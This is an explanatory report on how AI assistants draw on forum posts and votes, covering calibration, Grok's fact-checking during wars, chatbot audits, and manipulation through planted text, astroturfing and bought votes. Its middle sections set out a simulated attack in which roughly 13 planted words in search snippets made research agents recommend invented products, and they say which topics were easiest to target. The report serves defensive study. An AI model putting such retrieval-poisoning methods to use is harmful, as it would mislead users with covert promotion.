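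The correlations matter more if companies train models on such votes. A model would then get nearly the same reward for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one. Because it is easier to find a page on the same subject than one that supports the claim, training would favour adding links over checking them. Answers would look better supported without being more accurate. Training would also push models slightly away from Wikipedia and towards community sites, regardless of how accurate those sites are on the question.

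Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining votes with objective measures, such as whether the cited page supports the claim. That would remove the reward for irrelevant links, but not for false claims that the cited page supports.

### What a calibrated answer would say

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) argues that a model's confidence should match its chance of answering correctly from the evidence it has, and should change whenever new evidence changes that chance. The researchers trained a model to do this, and its confidence then depended on which evidence was present as well as how much there was. By that standard, another commenter repeating the pump theory should barely affect an assistant's confidence, while an owner who dried out the base and saw E15 disappear should affect it a lot.

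A thread about E15 might have 14 replies. Eight people blame the drain pump, but only one of them has replaced it, and the code came back the next day. Three blame a leak, and all three found water in the base. Two of them dried it out and the code cleared, though for one it returned within a week. In the last three replies, people argue about whether Bosch machines used to be better.

An assistant that counted opinions would find eight for the pump and three for the leak, and might report a dead pump with 73% confidence. Adding "may" or "some users say" to that answer would make it more cautious but leave the owner looking in the wrong place. A better answer would be:

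"E15 most likely means that water has reached the base of the machine, probably from a leak. Three owners in this thread looked there and found water. Most of the other replies blame the drain pump, but the only person who replaced it still got the code. Drying the base cleared the code for two owners, but it came back for one of them, so you may still need to find the leak. You can check the Bosch manual to confirm what the code means."

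This answer expresses more confidence in the diagnosis than in the remedy, a difference that a single percentage for the whole reply couldn't show. It also gives the number of people supporting each claim, so the owner can see how little evidence there is.

To replace "most likely" with "80%", a developer would have to collect many threads with known answers in which a few people who had tested something contradicted a larger group who hadn't, and count how often the few were right. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a general version of this method. It uses questions with known answers to correct a model's confidence scores, then looks up hedging phrases that fit the corrected score and rewrites the answer with them. Until someone does this with forum threads, it is safer to tell the reader that three owners found water than to give a percentage.

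## What happens when the event is still unfolding?

The replies about E15 came from owners who had had time to try a repair. In the first hours after a missile strike or a large fire, most posts come from people who have just seen something, or who have seen someone else's video of it. Votes, corrections and professional reports come later. A closed-book answer can't cover the event in the meantime, because the model was trained before it happened.

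The assistant can still reply that nobody knows yet. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs c, and "not known yet" is worth 0. If live posts lead the assistant to the right answer with probability q, answering is the better choice only when:

q > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, answering from the posts helps on balance only if they lead to the right answer more than half the time. For a question about an evacuation route, where a wrong answer might do three times as much harm as a right one does good, they would have to do so more than 75% of the time. Waiting usually makes the posts more likely to lead to the right answer, but that answer may then come too late to be useful.

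### How long corrections take on X

Researchers can study this trade-off in public exchanges on X, where users tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to reply, while Community Notes that raters found helpful appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. On 85.7% of the posts that received such a note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared.

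The gap was still large in early 2026. In the data behind *Fact-check?*, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Of the 29,294 posts that users asked about, 84.4% still had no note months later.

An assistant that called every doubtful post false would often be wrong. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Those are Grok's own verdicts, but in a sample, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones, excluding cases Perplexity couldn't settle.

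Readers often can't tell what sources a verdict is based on. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. An answer based on a news agency's report may therefore look the same as one based on other users' posts. This also limits research on Grok, since it's rarely possible to tell from a wrong reply whether a user's post caused the mistake.

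### One fake video and 312 replies

The best-known study of Grok during a war is *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank. The lab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published between 12 and 15 June 2025 and identified nearly 130,000 about the conflict. The study's error rate for Grok is based only on 312 replies about a single AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views.

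The man who posted the video said it was real and tagged Grok to prove it, but Grok's reply contradicted him. Other users kept asking Grok about the video, and its answers varied, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies identified the video as showing real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Some replies cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" as text in the video, but neither appeared in it.

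A Community Note was visible by 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note 67 times to explain that the video was fake, although it still called the footage real in a few replies. X users wrote the note, so both the false claim and the correction that improved Grok's answers came from user posts.

In another case, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were accurate about the strikes but gave no evidence about whether the video was real. Better sources might not have prevented the mistake, because a fake video of a real attack can be consistent with accurate reports of that attack.

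Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general, Esmail Qaani, was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. The post spreading it had more than four million views, and its author had published the same story earlier as an April Fool's joke. In the more than 170 replies that DFRLab checked, Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. The 31% figure from the airport case is therefore a poor estimate of how often Grok was wrong about the war overall. Grok may also handle written rumours better than pictures, but two cases are too few to establish that.

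### Grok and professional fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* (2026) covers more than 1.6 million requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Professional fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts. Grok's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version with 188 posts, cited in *Fact-check?*, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

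The ratings seem to have included verdicts between true and false, so two people could disagree about a post without either making a serious mistake. These figures don't mean that Grok was wrong about 42% of the time. By that standard, the fact-checkers would be wrong nearly as often. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts they both rated, but one called the post true and the other false in 13.6% of cases.

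The comparison covers ordinary political and economic claims as well as breaking news, and a fact-checker can research a post long after Grok has answered. A test of the first hours of an event would have to record Grok's reply at the time and judge it later against the established facts. To isolate the effect of user posts, it would also have to repeat the question with X posts removed from the search.

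Fast replies may also affect the supply of corrections. Indicator, a news site, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that found users requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than the earlier trend would suggest. If Grok caused the fall, it may have reduced the supply of notes like those that corrected it on the airport video. The evidence for this is weak, because a trend from three months of data is a rough guide to what would have happened otherwise. Bobek and colleagues also found that posts with more questions to Grok were not significantly more or less likely to get a helpful note.

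### Before and after a fact check

Grok can draw on professional fact-checks during an unfolding event if they arrive early. It did so in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On the first day, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab and killed 160 children and five staff. Some users claimed that footage from the school really came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. The Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings when people asked.

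ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts Grok's mentions of Factnameh, ASL19's own fact-checking service. Mentions rose from three on the day before the attack to 147 on the day itself, and reached 560, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April. ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the count shows that Grok can pick up a fact check within hours but does not measure how often Grok was right. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material.

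From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models on claims it was checking. Its reporters asked them a neutral question about each claim just before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

Many of the errors paired a real event with the wrong picture. After an arson attack in Golders Green, London, in March, Grok mistook an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances for a real image of the attack. It also identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. After Full Fact published its article on the ambulances, Grok cited it and corrected its answer.

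Full Fact's list contains 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before publication. After publication, at least one model still repeated the error on five of them. Grok, for example, still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. The sixth error after publication was new. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

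The drop from 33 claims to five suggests that a published fact check helps, though other outlets may have debunked some of the claims in the meantime. The results probably overstate how often ordinary users see these errors. Full Fact used developer interfaces, and Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. A model that can't open the picture has to judge it from the surrounding text, and may accept the caption's description of it.

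### Questions from the same day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on news that professionals had already reported. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, the researchers turned articles from six regional BBC services into 150 multiple-choice questions with five options. Each chatbot answered 2,100 questions with web search on. For four of the chatbots, the researchers also changed one fact in some of the American and Canadian questions to create a false premise.

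| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, questions with a false premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested |

In a separate comparison, live retrieval raised the models' accuracy from between 51 and 61% to between 89 and 97%. Even without search, they scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, although the events happened after their training. They could probably use general knowledge to rule out some of the answer options, but a user who asks an open question doesn't provide any. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy with search fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

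More than 70% of the errors came from retrieval. The search either found nothing useful or found a page on the same topic with different details. This was a particular problem in Hindi, where accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant crews. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but a model answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12%. The study counts that as an error because the answer differs from the BBC's, although the conflict is between two published sources.

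A user's question can carry a false premise from a user post to an assistant that never retrieves the post. For example, someone who has just seen the fake airport video may ask why Iran bombed the terminal. Recognising the false premise didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly because its search often found the right facts anyway.

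Forums are not prominent among the cited sources. English Wikipedia was the most cited site overall, and the other leading sources the researchers discuss are news organisations such as the Guardian and Al Jazeera. Even Grok, which has access to X, linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. Wikipedia is user-generated, but its editing rules make it very different from a thread of eyewitness posts.

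The design also gave forums little chance to help, because every question came from a BBC article, so a professional report existed before anyone asked. The researchers also seem to have used developer interfaces, where Reddit citations disappeared in Lee's test of product questions. The high scores therefore apply to same-day news that reporters have already covered, and may not hold in the hour before that coverage.

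### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims already spreading online. A typical audit uses 10 claims and asks about each in three ways. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says these represent an innocent user, one who asks leading questions, and one who wants help spreading the claim. Because NewsGuard chooses both the claims and the prompts to provoke errors, the error rates it reports are much higher than an ordinary user should expect.

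| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) blames the rise in false answers from 18% to 35% on web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they had previously declined. NewsGuard reported the same day that debunks, which the headline leaves out, also rose from 51% to 65%, and that the combined rate of false answers and refusals fell from 49% to 35%.

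If nothing else changed, the 31 percentage points of refusals became 17 points of false answers and 14 points of debunks. About 55% of the new answers would then have been false, compared with 26% of the answers chatbots gave in August 2024, so chatbots may have been declining the hardest questions. By the rule at the start of this section, answering those questions was worth it only if a false answer did somewhat less harm than a debunk did good.

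This calculation depends on two audits that tested different claims, and the results vary widely. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a false-answer rate of 20%, and a month later the rate was 35%. Chatbots can't have changed that much in a month, so most of the difference probably came from the choice of claims. By January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The latest edition, from May 2026, tested 11 chatbots on 10 claims, but readers must sign up to see the results.

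More recently, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July, they asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The first page of search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

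Some of these stories were months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond. In the first hours of most events, questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR cites work by the researcher Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools make more mistakes under those conditions.

NewsGuard lists social media posts among the sources that mislead chatbots, alongside little-read websites and AI-generated content farms, but doesn't say how many errors each caused. In August 2025, six chatbots repeated an insult falsely attributed to the leader of Moldova's parliament. Euronews (2025) reported that several linked to sites in a Russian propaganda network. The insult was planted on imitation news sites, so the case is weak evidence about what ordinary users post.

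### A rumour that reached the newspapers

During the June 2025 war, users on X shared screenshots from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 as proof that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au then ran the story. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* that six of 11 chatbots repeated the claim as fact six days after it first appeared. On X, Grok and Perplexity's bot also endorsed it, and the Perplexity bot cited "multiple credible reports".

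An assistant that ignored every user post could still have made this mistake, because the rumour had reached newspapers with good reliability ratings. A second chatbot would often have given the same false answer. The posts and articles were not independent evidence, because they relied on the same misread flight data. Talbot and Olson checked Flightradar24's own flight history for the flight numbers in the screenshots and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace.

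## How easily can planted posts and bought votes change answers?

Some people post on forums to change what AI assistants tell users, usually to sell something. In a Cornell simulation, adding about 13 words to one search result made an invented product appear in 22 to 37% of AI-written reports. There is much less evidence that planted posts change the answers of commercial assistants, and apparently none that bought votes do.

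### Four tactics

Suppose a company sells drain pumps and wants assistants to recommend them to anyone who asks about E15. It could plant text by writing a comment for assistants to repeat, pay people to pose as satisfied customers (astroturfing), or buy upvotes for comments that blame E15 on the pump. Brigading, in which a group enters a discussion together to vote or post, doesn't require money and may be motivated by a grudge or a political cause. One campaign can combine all four tactics.

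| Tactic | What it changes on the forum | How it could affect an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text | Adds a claim | The search returns the text and the model repeats it |
| Astroturfing | Adds several claims that look independent | More threads match the search, and the model sees apparent agreement |
| Vote buying | Raises the score of a post or comment | The text moves to where the assistant is more likely to read it |
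| Brigading | Raises or lowers scores, or adds many replies | A wrong comment becomes easier to find, or a right one harder |

Votes can't add a claim to an answer. They can only change which of the existing comments an assistant is likely to receive.

### The Cornell simulation

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell tested planted text on three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. An outsider can't predict the series of searches each agent generates from a question, but could still target the agents because differently worded questions often led to the same pages.

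The study's 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract or where to have brunch in Detroit. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, made 19 citations to one video about cancelling Xfinity.

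For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. Without changing anything on the real web, they placed a program between the search engine and the agent. Whenever the chosen page appeared in the results, the program added to its snippet about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. Otherwise, the agent received ordinary results.

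For the attack to work, the search had to return the page and the report had to name the product:

share of all reports naming the product = share of runs that received the text × share of those runs that named the product

For STORM, this is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37%. For the last two rows of the table, the researchers altered three pages per topic instead of one.

| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
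| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that received the planted text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Of those runs, reports that named the product | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All reports that named the product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| All reports, with text in three snippets | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| All reports, with text in three full threads | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

No report named an invented product unless the agent had received the planted text, so the names can't be coincidences. The paper's abstract describes 38 to 51% as the share of reports that cited the text, but the detailed results show that it is the share that named the product after the agent received the text. Citations were more common. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it, though it named the product in only half of those cases.

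Some press figures differ from those in the current version because they come from an earlier draft. 404 Media reported in June that nearly a quarter of all citations went to user-generated sites, while the current version gives 17 to 19% for the three open-source agents.

The reports often presented the planted claim as other people's experience. One planted line said that many customers used CancelEase, an invented service, to end their Xfinity contracts. STORM's report repeated this more cautiously as "some customers have turned to services like CancelEase", though these customers don't exist.

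### Snippets and whole threads

For the main result, the researchers added 13 words directly to the search snippet, which is usually about 25 words long, so the planted text made up about a third of what the agent read from that page. The result doesn't show what a 13-word Reddit comment can do, because the search engine would first have to choose that comment as the part of the thread to show.

A comment that closely matches the question may be more likely to appear in the snippet, but the study didn't test how often new comments appear there.

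The test with full threads avoids this problem. The agents received whole Reddit discussions, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of planted text at the end. The planted text made up only 0.5 to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but the product still appeared in 18 to 31% of all reports. This is better evidence about real comments, because the agents received the planted text along with the rest of the discussion. The planted text was also ten times as long as in the main test, and the researchers put it in three threads.

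### Why some topics were easier targets

Topics differed partly in how often the agents received the planted text. People discuss dating apps and cancelling Xfinity at length on forums, and the same few threads contain answers to many versions of the question. None of the agents received the planted text when asked about weight-loss supplements. Few user-generated pages recurred on that topic, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that sources such as health authorities' websites dominated the results.

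Once the agents had retrieved the text, their use of it also varied by topic. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45 to 100% of these reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30%. The researchers guess that another towing company fits naturally into a list of alternatives, while models are more likely to treat an unfamiliar cryptocurrency as suspect.

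The form of the question may also matter. When the user asked which of two vacuum cleaners was better, Co-STORM named the planted product in only 14% of the reports it wrote after receiving the text, and STORM did so in only 18%, perhaps because a question comparing two products gives little reason to mention a third. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so these percentages are rough.

All of these tests involved adding a new name to an answer, not replacing a true fact with a false one. The results apply more directly to "who repairs Bosch dishwashers near me?" than to "what does E15 mean?", where a planted claim would conflict with Bosch's own page. The closest evidence on conflicting facts is the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which Gemini Deep Research adopted false conclusions from uploaded social media posts in 28% of reports.

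### An invented supplement

After the first version of the paper came out, Zhang and colleagues learned that companies were already targeting Reddit's supplement forums, so they ran another simulation on that subject, using only Co-STORM. They adapted 460 questions from posts on forums such as r/Peptides and r/biohacking, choosing compounds with little reliable evidence. In their example, they planted a line claiming that the compound the user had asked about was disappointing and that switching to another one, which doesn't exist, had improved energy and recovery.

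Co-STORM received the altered snippet for 99 questions and named the invented compound in 46 of 460 reports (10%). When it received the snippet, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to its rate of 50.6% in the main test. The overall rate was lower mostly because the searches returned the planted text less often, rather than because the agent was more careful about health.

The planted text still reached more than a fifth of these questions, although it almost never reached the supplement questions in the main test. Those questions asked for the best supplements for building muscle or losing weight, and official advice on both is easy to find. Forum posts may be most of what is written about an obscure compound, so answers may be easiest to manipulate where users most need a reliable source.

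In the paper's example, one planted line was the only basis for the report's claim that "some" users had switched to the invented compound. The 10% includes every report that named the compound, however mildly, so some may not have been strong recommendations.

### How far the Cornell results extend

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models might be less likely to recommend an unfamiliar restaurant or supplement, but this would need to be tested.

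Zhang and colleagues didn't attack commercial agents, because they would have had to publish false text on the real web. But the citations of two commercial agents suggest very different levels of risk. Gemini Deep Research cited 102 user-generated pages for two or more questions on the same topic, so an attacker would have many possible targets. OpenAI Deep Research cited hardly any such pages. Zhang and colleagues also cite Mochizuki and others, who found that outsiders could easily change 7 to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

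The researchers chose topics where agents were likely to use forums and where manipulation would be profitable or harmful, so the 22 to 37% is also not an estimate for everyday questions.

The simulation also left out moderation. The planted text was there whenever the page came up, but on Reddit a moderator might delete it before a search engine indexed it. Nobody measured how many planted comments would survive that long, but if half did, for example, Co-STORM's 31% would fall to about 15%.

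A planted post's chance of surviving probably varies a lot between communities. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which some communities actively moderated misinformation while others consistently upvoted sources with low credibility. On Chinese Wikipedia, which also depends on volunteers, hundreds of one editor's fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

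### What the moderators of r/biohackers saw

The best-documented case of suspected astroturfing aimed at AI answers comes from r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment with supplements and unproven treatments. It has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new standalone posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, though members can still discuss both in weekly threads. Peptides include approved drugs as well as products that have had no human trials.

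*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators gave two reasons: interest in peptides had grown sharply, and "companies are using us for AEO" (AI-engine optimisation, the business of getting brands into AI answers). One moderator worried about vendors trying to get "kids to source from them".

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes the pattern that most worried the moderators. Someone posts a vague question that almost every member has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Members reply in good faith, and other accounts then mention a brand in what looks like ordinary conversation. Some of these accounts have long, unremarkable histories, and some belong to real people who are paid. The moderators said they had learned to recognise the pattern but feared punishing honest members who happened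 to mention a product.

One of the moderators later told 404 Media about a user who had asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After several comments, the user added a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, but 404 Media had no independent confirmation.

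The ban is good evidence that promotion had become a serious problem for the forum, but weaker evidence about AI answers. The moderators inferred the companies' aims from the posts, and nobody compared chatbots' answers before and after the campaign. A company that only wanted to sell peptides to 830,000 interested readers might write similar posts. The ban also left older threads up, and assistants can still find them.

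Other forums have had similar trouble. eMarketer's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that a community for business software banned promotional posts in June after a flood of marketing. Moderators of r/jewelry told members to watch for disguised advertising after the retailer Brilliant Earth posted a job opening for a "Reddit strategy manager". A company can fill that job without planning to deceive anyone, so the warning shows only that the moderators were suspicious.

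### Firms that sell placement

Some companies openly sell this service. RedRover, as quoted by Koebler, offers "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts" to improve clients' positions in search results and AI answers. This advertising does not show that the service works.

Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM creates Reddit content for brands, gives slightly better evidence. She told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star as *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day of their creation and that Reddit had since removed some of them. According to the article, she plans to keep publishing so that new posts replace the deleted ones. If many agencies do the same, it matters less how long each post stays up, because a client needs only one post to be online when a user asks.

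Ahmed also said that some clients in niche industries had earned citations after creating and moderating their own subreddits. A company that moderates a forum can decide which complaints stay up, and a reader who follows the assistant's link may not realise this.

Her account suggests that promotional posts can reach a commercial assistant. But she sells the service and gives no success rate, and a citation doesn't show that the post changed the recommendation.

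PPC Land also mentions a 2025 experiment in which the experimenters changed answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity by putting text on expired web domains. This shows that planted text can influence commercial assistants, but the experiment avoided the main obstacles on a forum, where moderators can delete posts and readers can vote them down.

Planting posts on Reddit may have become less valuable since ChatGPT's Reddit citations fell in August 2026. Adam Collins, Reddit's chief communications officer, told Axios that brands using the site to "hack" their way into AI answers risked annoying customers with "no guarantees of a positive result elsewhere". Reddit has an interest in discouraging these brands, but the fall in citations supports his point that results aren't guaranteed. Planted text could still influence answers that don't cite it.

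### What bought and coordinated votes do

Fake votes can make a post much more or less visible. Vice reports that researchers at the consulting firm Thinkst created fake Reddit accounts and voted with them as a group. On r/netsec, a computer security forum with about 130,000 subscribers at the time, they easily sent posts to the front page. They had more trouble on r/worldnews, which had over 6 million subscribers, but could still push posts down, for example from 70 points to 30.

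In an old experiment, the r/netsec moderators identified only 20 of the 50 fake accounts on their forum. Reddit's detection has changed since, so the same accounts might not last as long today.

In *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*, Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018) call this way of changing a thread's visibility "score boosting." In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, posts that received a single random upvote were 24% more likely to reach the front page.

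Votes are also cheap. The Next Web (2017) published an account by a publicity firm, Hack PR, that bought upvotes for news stories about its campaign. The firm spent $255 and said that more than 50 media outlets covered the campaign within the first few days. It is unclear how much the bought votes contributed, because the firm had no comparison without them and the coverage would have attracted genuine readers too.

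Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) estimates that about 40 cents would buy enough upvotes to bring a planted post into the score range of posts that chatbots quote. The estimate uses a seller's price of two cents per upvote, which implies about 20 votes. It assumes that Reddit doesn't remove the votes and that a higher score makes a chatbot more likely to quote the post. If chatbots often quote posts with only about 20 votes, they may be choosing posts for how well they fit the question, in which case buying votes would achieve little.

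Reddit revokes close to two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. The figure shows how common fake voting is, but not how many fake votes Reddit misses or how long the revoked ones counted. A fake vote may also have an effect after Reddit removes it, because early votes attract genuine ones.

### From bought votes to a changed answer

No published study seems to have followed fake votes all the way to a changed AI answer. Thinkst showed that coordinated votes change visibility. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers tends to select comments with high scores, but that is a correlation. The Cornell simulation showed that text can change an agent's report once the agent has the text. Zhang and colleagues mention bot upvotes as a way to move planted text up the page, but didn't test this, and their attack worked without votes.

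Researchers could use a simulation to test the missing step, whether changes in votes change an assistant's answers, without placing fake votes on Reddit. They would keep each thread's text the same, change only the scores and comment order, and compare the answers.

Bought votes are most likely to change answers in Reddit Answers, because its choice of comments closely follows their scores. Assistants that read only search snippets may never receive the scores, so votes could affect their answers only indirectly, by changing which threads and comments are easy to find.

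Downvotes could harm accuracy more than upvotes because Reddit Answers rarely uses comments with a score of zero or below. If coordinated voters pushed the only reply about a leak below zero, Reddit Answers might tell the owner to replace the pump. That answer would use only comments written in good faith, so a moderator who searched the thread for planted text would find none.

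## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

A planted comment can change an answer only if it stays up on the forum, appears in a search and gets past any checks the assistant makes. Reddit, search companies and AI developers can try to stop it at each step. Most of the safeguards researchers have tested look for manipulation, so they would let through an honest comment that wrongly blames E15 on the drain pump.

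### Checks on the forum

In March 2026, Reddit said it would ask suspicious accounts to prove that a person was using them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that these requests will be rare and that users can pass with Face ID or a passkey, a login stored on their device. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. An "[App]" label began appearing on the profiles of permitted bots on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

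Reddit's human verification checks should make it harder to run hundreds of fake accounts, but they won't stop a real person who is paid to pose as a satisfied customer. Reddit wants to confirm that there is a person behind the account, "not who that person is", as Huffman put it in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). This anonymity protects people who post about their health or their employer, but also those who are paid to post.

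In July, Reddit reported that its automated systems, which now use language models to look for covert marketing, had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. It said users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. The Star and Social Media Today give this as a fall from a year earlier, and Engadget as a fall from the previous three months. Reddit can only count spam it recognises, so the figure is probably a poor measure of the well-disguised posts that worry moderators most.

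There is little evidence from outside Reddit about how well its safeguards work. The marketer Shanzila Ahmed, some of whose posts Reddit removed, told The Star that the risk of account suspensions had grown, but she accepts this as part of the business. In an earlier case, which became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on the forum r/changemyview and tried to launch 34 accounts that posted AI-written comments. They said that within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 accounts from other users. The other 13 carried on, and the forum's moderators counted about 1,700 comments from the experiment. Reddit's newer tools might do better, but a company selling drain pumps would need only one of its accounts to stay active.

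Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, according to Reddit. They can tighten the rules, as r/biohackers did when it banned new standalone posts on peptides, but honest members then lose those discussions too. Tingwei Zhang of the Cornell team told 404 Media that a planted restaurant tip looks just like a real one, and a moderator can't forbid people to recommend restaurants. He thinks the problem is more for AI companies to solve, though he sees "no easy fix".

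### Leaving forums out

An assistant can avoid planted forum posts by never reading forums. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM, one of their three open-source research agents, by blocking eight sites: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. The block stops any attack that depends on those sites, because the agent never receives their text. The table compares the agent's reports on the same 176 questions with and without the block.

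| Average per question | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so each report had fewer sources. The quality score is a language model's rating of coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. A fall of 0.04 is equivalent to one rating in 25 dropping by one point, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

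Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that blocking these sites "degrades output quality". They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and barely registers the loss of informal, first-hand accounts. That is a fair criticism, but it also means the score can't show that losing those accounts made the reports worse. The experiment supports the narrower claim that reports became slightly shorter and drew on fewer sources. It doesn't show whether they became more or less accurate, because the score didn't measure accuracy.

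The researchers picked topics on which community advice can be useful, so the small loss from blocking forums should be even smaller on most other topics. But the agent normally read only a search snippet of about 25 words from each Reddit thread, so it had little community knowledge to lose. An assistant that reads whole threads could lose much more. The small average loss may also include large losses on a few questions, such as how to get through Xfinity's cancellation process.

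A list of blocked sites is an imprecise safeguard. This one blocked Wikipedia but not Stack Overflow, and it would not stop text planted on a small forum or a fake news site.

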